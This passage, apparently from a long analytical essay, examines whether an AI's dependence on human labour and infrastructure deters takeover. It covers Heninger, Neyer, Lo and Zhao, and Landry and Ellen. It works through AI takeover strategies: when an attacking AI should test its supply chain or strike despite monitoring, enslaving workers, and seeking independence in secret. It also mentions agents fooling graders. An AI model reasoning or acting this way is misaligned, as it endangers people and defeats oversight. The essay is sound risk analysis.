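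### Expected and unexpected shocks

Complexity and fragility are also harder to separate than the parity reply suggests, because engineers often add complexity to prevent failure. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle described the consequences in a 1999 theory called highly optimised tolerance. One of their examples is a model forest on a square grid, where sparks fall more often in some places than others. If trees grow at random, the forest yields most when they cover about 59 per cent of the squares, since above that density one spark can burn most of it. A planner who knows where sparks usually fall can plant far more trees and protect them with narrow firebreaks, so that the forest yields more and rarely has a large fire. But if the sparks start to fall elsewhere, or a firebreak has a gap, the losses can be enormous.

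A small calculation in the spirit of their later work shows the trade-off. Suppose an operator divides a fixed budget between protection against hazard A and hazard B, and the loss from each hazard is one divided by the share of the budget spent on it. If A causes 99 per cent of incidents, the average loss is

0.99/a + 0.01/b, where a + b = 1

The average loss is lowest, at 1.2, when a is about 0.91 and b about 0.09. An even split would give 2. But if B turns out to cause 99 per cent of the incidents, the optimised budget gives an average loss of about 10.9, more than five times that of the even split, because the operator reduced protection against the rare hazard to increase protection against the familiar one.

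The Iberian blackout fits this pattern. The grid's automatic defences were built for a shortage of power, but according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout in continental Europe to involve rising voltage and cascading disconnections of generators. Most large data centres had prepared for a power cut and came through it, but fewer had prepared for tankers being unable to move and phones not working.

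Shreedhar and colleagues found something similar when they mapped more than 20,000 high-voltage substations in Europe. In their simulation, losing the 5 per cent most central substations directly cut power to only 0.1 per cent of internet exchange sites. Once the failure split the grid into islands, the share rose to between 9 and 52 per cent, depending on which islands kept their power. Strengthening ten well-chosen substations greatly reduced the damage from an attacker who disabled ten, but the best choice of ten depended on the kind of threat the operator expected.

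Food production has the same weakness. Moersdorf and colleagues cite research that describes the world's food system as "robust, yet fragile". Trade makes up for a poor harvest in one country, but it depends on a few large exporters such as the United States, and losing one could disrupt the rest. Carlson and Doyle's result therefore applies to people too, and a world that farmed less efficiently would lose less in a collapse.

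People can also handle shocks that nobody planned for. The staff in Madrid had no procedure for draining their cars. One of ESpanix's member companies, with no phones, sent messages between two sites through the management port of its routers. A general-purpose worker with a simple tool can help in almost any emergency, while a robot that only swaps cables can help in far fewer. The proposer's AI is assumed to have this flexibility, since it has von Neumann's intelligence and two robots that can take on any task. Like the planner's forest, a collective of narrow machines would be safe from the faults its designers had foreseen but very vulnerable to any others.

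Whether people and AIs differ only in complexity depends on which AI is meant. Today's systems are more fragile than humankind when outside support ends, because they stop within days and cannot start again. A collective of AIs with flexible robots, its own power and a working chip industry could recover from most losses, as a human population can. The main remaining difference would be complexity, because the collective's upkeep would still involve many more kinds of parts and skills than growing food by hand.

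## What dependence on people means for the risk of an AI takeover

Today's AI systems would stop running within days if all human work stopped, so an AI that killed everyone now would almost certainly destroy itself too. In a post for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger uses this to argue that both sides can lose a conflict. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second.

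### An attack that would also destroy the AI

His argument runs as follows:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to pursue them.
2. Its survival depends on a power grid, chip factories and much other work that people now do.
3. It cannot be confident of doing this work itself until it has tested every step.
4. Therefore an AI that killed everyone before those tests would be gambling with its own goals.

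One of the four objections Heninger considers is that a very capable AI might work out how to run the supply chain. He agrees that it might, but says it would be relying on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the danger to the AI without removing it, because most people have such hands and still have to learn each trade.

The AI could also run the tests before it attacked. Heninger replies that people would notice, since a chip factory or a power grid is much harder to hide than an intention. But the AI would not have to hide the tests. A company that can save money by automating a chip factory will ask its AI to do so, and the AI would gain experience from the work. Heninger sees the danger in an extreme request, such as designing spacecraft that can copy themselves. A request to run one factory would alarm few people, but enough such requests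 would amount to the same test.

The risk of detection also has an effect that he leaves out. Let p be the chance that an untested supply chain would work, P the chance that a tested one would, and d the chance that people would catch and stop the AI during the tests. For an AI that is set on attacking, testing first is better if

(1 − d) × P > p

Suppose p is 30 per cent and P is 95 per cent. If d is 40 per cent, testing first gives the AI a 57 per cent chance of success, so it should wait. If d is 80 per cent, testing first gives only a 19 per cent chance, so an immediate attack is more likely to succeed. Close monitoring could therefore lead such an AI to attack immediately, which Heninger expects it to avoid, unless it would do better still by leaving people alone.

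The third objection is that the AI could enslave people with the right skills, or persuade them to help, until it had learned their work. Heninger thinks this is possible but hard, because those people live all over the world and the AI would need every relevant group. That may overstate the difficulty, because the workers would only have to keep coming to work, whether or not they agreed with the AI's plans, and power stations usually stay staffed after a coup.

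Finally, an AI might not care whether it doomed itself. Heninger replies that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. He admits that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do the same. His argument therefore applies only to an AI that plans far ahead and understands its own needs. It leaves out an AI that misjudges how much it depends on people, or one that carries out the orders of a human who wants mass death.

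A commenter on Heninger's post agrees that an AI would need people for some time, but thinks the interesting question is how long. The commenter objects that Heninger never imagines being the AI and trying to solve the problem. The criticism is fair, since an AI with its own power and salvaged chips might last for decades. It would still be betting that it could restart chipmaking before the chips ran out, so Heninger's argument still gives a careful AI a reason to delay a takeover, though it doesn't show for how long.

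### Would a resource-seeking AI look after people?

Mark Neyer goes further than Heninger and argues that an AI would actively support people. He was responding to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which uses a mathematical model to show why agents with very different goals would all gather resources.

The model divides the universe into n regions. An agent spends resources on actions in each region, and some actions produce more resources than they use. The agent chooses the plan with the highest utility, a number that measures how good the final state is by the agent's own standards:

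U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. If Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there, the agent is indifferent to that region. Suppose the agent can draw resources from such a region without lasting loss, and these resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan then draws resources from that region. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

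In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a four-bit region it doesn't care about, and there are four 0s in a region it does care about. The agent burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the four 0s into 1s. If it cared about the people's region, it would set the bits there to 1 or burn them, regardless of the pattern the people preferred.

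The theorem does not imply that the agent will harm anyone, since the agent could also obtain a region's resources through trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that the agent will trade as long as trade yields more than force. They expect force to yield more once the agent is much stronger than humanity, partly because living things hold so much energy. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries roughly 100 million joules in plants and other living matter.

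Neyer objects to three simplifying assumptions in the model: that the agent knows everything, that it exists apart from its resources, and that nothing it owns wears out. He thinks each is harmless alone, but together they remove every way the agent could destroy itself by accident. A real AI would consist of parts that fail at random, and would rely on suppliers it could only partly observe. It would have to know which things in the world it needed for its upkeep. Counting too many would slow it down by leaving some resources unused, but counting too few could be fatal, because it might consume something it needed, such as the crew of its power station. He therefore expects a careful AI to be "extremely gentle" with everyone around it.

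Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent stands outside its environment and has unrealistic planning abilities. They also suggest that its death could be represented crudely by having it lose all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states. If losing the power station's crew had that effect, attacking the crew would do the agent lasting harm, and the best plan would keep the crew at work. Neyer has therefore found a situation in which using force is not worthwhile, but the theorem allows for such situations, so he has not refuted it.

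On his argument, people are safe only while the AI needs them or can't tell whether it does. That might protect a great many people, since power engineers need farmers, doctors and teachers. But it would not protect everyone, and it gives the AI no reason to let anyone make their own decisions. Donald Hobson, who commented on the essay, expects an AI to identify exactly which agents it wants to support and to quickly end its reliance on human-made chips.

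Neyer also raises the possibility of waiting for dangerous AIs to kill themselves by accident. Hobson replies that this would have to happen every time, and that the twentieth AI could learn from the others' failures. Even if each of 20 AIs independently had a 90 per cent chance of destroying itself, the chance that all 20 would do so would be 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent.

### Gradual automation and forced labour

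Richard Ngo's reply was more damaging. He thought the essay argued well against suddenly killing humans, but not against gradually replacing them all with machines. Automation happens anyway as machines become cheaper than workers, and it also reduces people's power over the future, which benefits an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. Ngo added that many rulers who needed cheap labour had enslaved people instead of treating them gently.

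Neyer accepts the first point and turns to warning signs, such as his sealed data centre that repairs itself. He doubts that machines will ever be much cheaper than people, who need little power, heal themselves and are made of common materials. Hobson counters that people need food, and that plants capture sunlight about a tenth as efficiently as solar panels.

Neyer agreed that forced labour was a real risk but thought an AI would need a single world government to impose it, because if several states remained, those that had not enslaved their people would attack the machines of those that had. History gives this argument little support, since slavery lasted for thousands of years among rival states that often traded with one another. An AI that controlled one large country might find most of the workers it needed there and buy the rest of its supplies abroad.

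### Three outcomes

These disagreements are easier to settle when the different events called "takeover" are kept separate. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes three. An AI could kill everyone and itself without having robots. It could also rule the world without robots by enslaving people. It would need robots and industry that work independently of people only if it wanted to rule a world with no people.

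| Outcome | How long the AI must manage without people | Does it need self-sufficient AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, and the AI survives | Indefinitely | Yes, at the latest when its stocks run out |
| Human extinction, and the AI perishes | Until the last survivors are beyond recovery | No |
| Loss of control, with people kept as workers | Not at all | No |

An AI that could not keep running without people would still have difficulty driving them extinct. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, describes his team's attempt to work out whether an AI could do it. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to pursue them, so one of his four requirements is that it can keep operating without human support. The other three are that it aims at extinction, controls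 the necessary physical systems, and persuades people to help it and to hide what it is doing.

An AI could finish an attack without being self-sufficient, as long as it kept running until the end. A data centre on backup generators would not last long enough, but a collective of AIs running on salvaged chips might, even if it stopped working later. Some harm could also continue after the AI stopped working. For example, Vermeer's team considered industrial gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer stresses that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which makes extinction through an AI's carelessness less likely. The team judged that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to kill everyone.

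People could lose control to an AI that cannot maintain itself, because they would go on doing its upkeep. An AI that depended on people would have two motives for taking control. It would want to keep them alive as workers and to stop them from building a competitor. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a humanity which has just built one superintelligence could build another if left alone. The post offers this as a reason for an AI to kill people, but for an AI that could not yet replace them, it would be a reason to control them tightly.

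Control could then lead to the first outcome. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes power in one country through human figureheads and has robots build more robots there before it attacks the rest of the world. The post estimates that this construction might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. A year looks far too short, since TSMC took more than three years to build one factory in Arizona and start production, even with access to all the world's suppliers. But a delay would matter less to an AI that already governed the country.

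In *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity*, Fix (2023) dismisses warnings of extinction as nonsense that plays on science fiction about machines conquering people. Existential risk normally includes a permanent loss of control as well as extinction, so conquest would count too. As long as machines cannot maintain themselves, an AI cannot kill everyone and survive. But it could still kill everyone and then stop working, if it was mistaken, indifferent to its own survival or obedient to a destructive person. It could also conquer people and have them provide the supply chain that Fix says machines lack. To show that the risk is zero, he would have to show that no AI could do either of these things and that machines will never support themselves. His argument about metabolism does not address the first point, and forecasts of self-sufficient AI, though uncertain, make the second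 hard to assume.

### When helping people pays

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine this idea with a model of natural selection. In the model, behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common, even though the AIs do not plan or reason about their survival.

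The model groups instances into lineages that share weights and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either does something useful for people or works only on its own replication. Helping uses a share c of the resources that would otherwise go to new copies. With probability p, the lineage suffers a common-cause failure, a shock such as a power failure or a fault in the shared weights that hits all its instances at once.

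What happens next depends on restoration, which is whatever brings instances back after a shock, such as people repairing the software or supplying new hardware. In the model, h is human restoration, the number of extra instances that each restored instance leaves in the next generation, and a is the lineage's own restoration, the number each instance leaves without help. People try to restore the instances that helped them. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s = 1 means perfect judgement and s = 0.5 means they can't tell the two apart.

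If people give no other rewards, and s is above 0.5, selection favours a lineage in which the share of helpful behaviour is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance. If people judge perfectly and a lineage cannot restore itself, a lineage that never helps disappears at the first shock, while one that always helps grows slowly in normal times. A mixture does best in the long run. The second term subtracts for people's mistakes, which let selfish instances recover for nothing, and the third subtracts for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

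Suppose shocks come in 2 per cent of cycles and helping uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources. Even with perfect judgement and no self-restoration, f is 0.02/0.10, or 20 per cent, so 80 per cent of behaviour is selfish. If a lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as people can restore it, f falls to about 10 per cent. At about a fifth of people's capacity, f reaches zero, so an AI could lose its incentive to help people long before it could do without them.

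Poor judgement has the same effect. With these numbers, people must judge correctly more than about 86 per cent of the time, or selection favours giving no help at all. When s is 0.5, selfish lineages share the benefits of help without the burden of giving it, however much all lineages need people. Butler's idea fails in its simple form because dependence protects people only if they can withhold repair from the AIs that harm them.

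Lo and Zhao identify several ways in which the protection can disappear:

- **Investment in self-repair.** Once resources spent on self-restoration bring back more instances than the same resources spent on helping people, selection switches abruptly from one to the other.
- **Growth in numbers.** If people's total capacity for repair is fixed, each instance's share shrinks as AIs multiply, while its own capacity stays the same.
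- **Free riding by people.** Judging AIs takes effort, but everyone benefits from better-behaved ones, so people who leave the work to others can do better.

Penalties are only a partial remedy. In one of the paper's examples, people cut the replication of AIs they judge selfish, and their judgements have a 10 per cent error rate. A cut between about 12 and 56 per cent favours real help. A smaller cut leaves selfish AIs with an advantage, while a larger one favours AIs that merely appear helpful, because mistaken penalties reduce the replication of honest AIs too much. The paper compares this with a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

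Help can also continue at a level too low to save people. In the model, helpful behaviour raises human population growth and selfish behaviour lowers it, and both effects increase with the number of AIs. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which the AIs had some ability to restore themselves, using the same starting point but different random shocks. In 52 per cent of them, human population growth made the AIs helpful enough within ten human generations for the population to keep growing. The timing of the shocks could decide the result. In one failed run, too few shocks came early, so the AIs multiplied before there were enough people to influence them.

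If AIs cannot restore themselves at all, the model expresses the dependence claim mathematically. As the human population declines, repairs fail, so each shock removes more AIs and the harm to people lessens. The human population therefore cannot shrink permanently to zero, although it may crash and recover repeatedly.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The model treats population as a continuous quantity, so the population can fall to a fraction of a person, and no real species could recover from that. The model also describes harm that builds up with the number of AIs over generations, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario is an attack that takes a second. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of most of the inputs. The most important finding here, which does not depend on exact values, is that AIs can need people without benefiting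 them, so something has to link the need to the benefit.

### Machines that no longer need people

The philosopher Forrest Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen start from the same facts about upkeep as Neyer but reach the opposite conclusion. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen argues that a general AI able to maintain itself would eventually make the Earth unlivable for people, even if nobody had given it a harmful goal. He calls this process substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something runs on, such as silicon for a chip or living tissue for a mind.

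The argument has these steps:

1. An AI's parts wear out, so an AI that maintains itself must make new parts and run the mines, chemical plants and factories behind them.
2. The parts and programs vary over time, and all of them have side effects on their surroundings.
3. Those whose side effects help to create the conditions for more parts like them become more common.
4. No control system can detect and correct all these effects.
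5. Machines need different conditions from people, so the environment drifts away from what people can survive.

Ellen illustrates the last step with temperature. Chipmaking involves heat above 1,400°C, and computers run best when very cold, but a human body needs to stay near room temperature. He reports Landry's estimate that ecosystems everywhere would die in less than 500 years, but gives no calculation for it. He says evolution would work much faster on machines than on animals, because hardware takes days or months to make and the machines could reuse existing programs and factories.

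The main objection in the comments is that planning works faster than selection. A capable AI that wanted people to live could notice the drift and prevent it. It could use checksums to detect corrupted software, have copies of itself inspect one another, or put most of its industry on uninhabited planets. If these measures failed, it could shut itself down. The forum post *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, which presents the case at greater length, contains a similar exchange about a single AI that shares human goals and controls the world.

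Ellen replies that this assumes such an AI could keep its goals, which he disputes. He says a flipped bit is simple to correct, but nobody can define every possible error in a network of factories. Monitoring each part also takes more parts, which have their own side effects, and the variants that spread are the ones that go undetected.

Ellen is right that low-level checks don't solve the whole problem. A checksum can show that an AI's weights are unchanged, but not that its factories are harmless. But his conclusion doesn't follow from the fourth step, because a control system can limit dangerous effects without tracking every effect. People measured the damage to the ozone layer and stopped nearly all production of the gases responsible, without tracing each molecule. A furnace can also run at 1,400°C in a well-insulated building without the planet being hot. To show that extinction is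 inevitable, Ellen would need to prove that the uncontrolled effects add up to lethal conditions before anyone or anything can respond.

The weaker form of Landry and Ellen's argument is more plausible. Industry already changes the air, water and land in ways that harm people, even though people run it and need to breathe. A machine economy without people would lack that check. The danger they describe therefore begins when machines no longer depend on people. From then on, only a deliberate effort by the machines, or by people who still controlled them, could replace the protection that dependence gave.

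### Bargaining power

Yamakawa, who listed the technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, points out that as long as an AI lacks them, people can offer it physical work in return for cooperation. Humanity might therefore deliberately delay AI's independence to keep this bargaining power. But he warns that if AI systems are meant to preserve themselves, the delay could harden their conflict with people. He suggests that the conflict might be avoidable if AI succeeded in promoting the technologies for its own upkeep.

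People's bargaining power depends on what the AI would lose if they stopped work, and how soon. Cutting off electricity and fuel would affect a data centre within days, while a refusal to supply new chips might take years to matter. People would also have to act together, because one technician who stays at home is easy to replace, but competing companies or countries may each prefer to keep their own AI running.

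The threat also works only if people could bear to carry it out. If hospitals, banks and farms come to rely on AI, switching it off would harm people. Once an industry passed the stage that Ajeya Cotra calls parity, where losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, the AIs would have the stronger position there, even though they still could not survive without people.

Neither of the policies Yamakawa describes is safe in every case. An AI that wants to survive and expects people to keep it dependent forever has a reason to seek independence in secret or take control of its suppliers. Helping it become independent might remove that motive, but it would also remove the main obstacle to the first of the three outcomes, in which an AI causes human extinction and survives. Which policy is better depends largely on the AI's goals. Delay gives people time to find out what those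 goals are. Lo and Zhao's reasoning implies that delay helps most if people use the time to support the systems that benefit them and refuse to repair those that do not.
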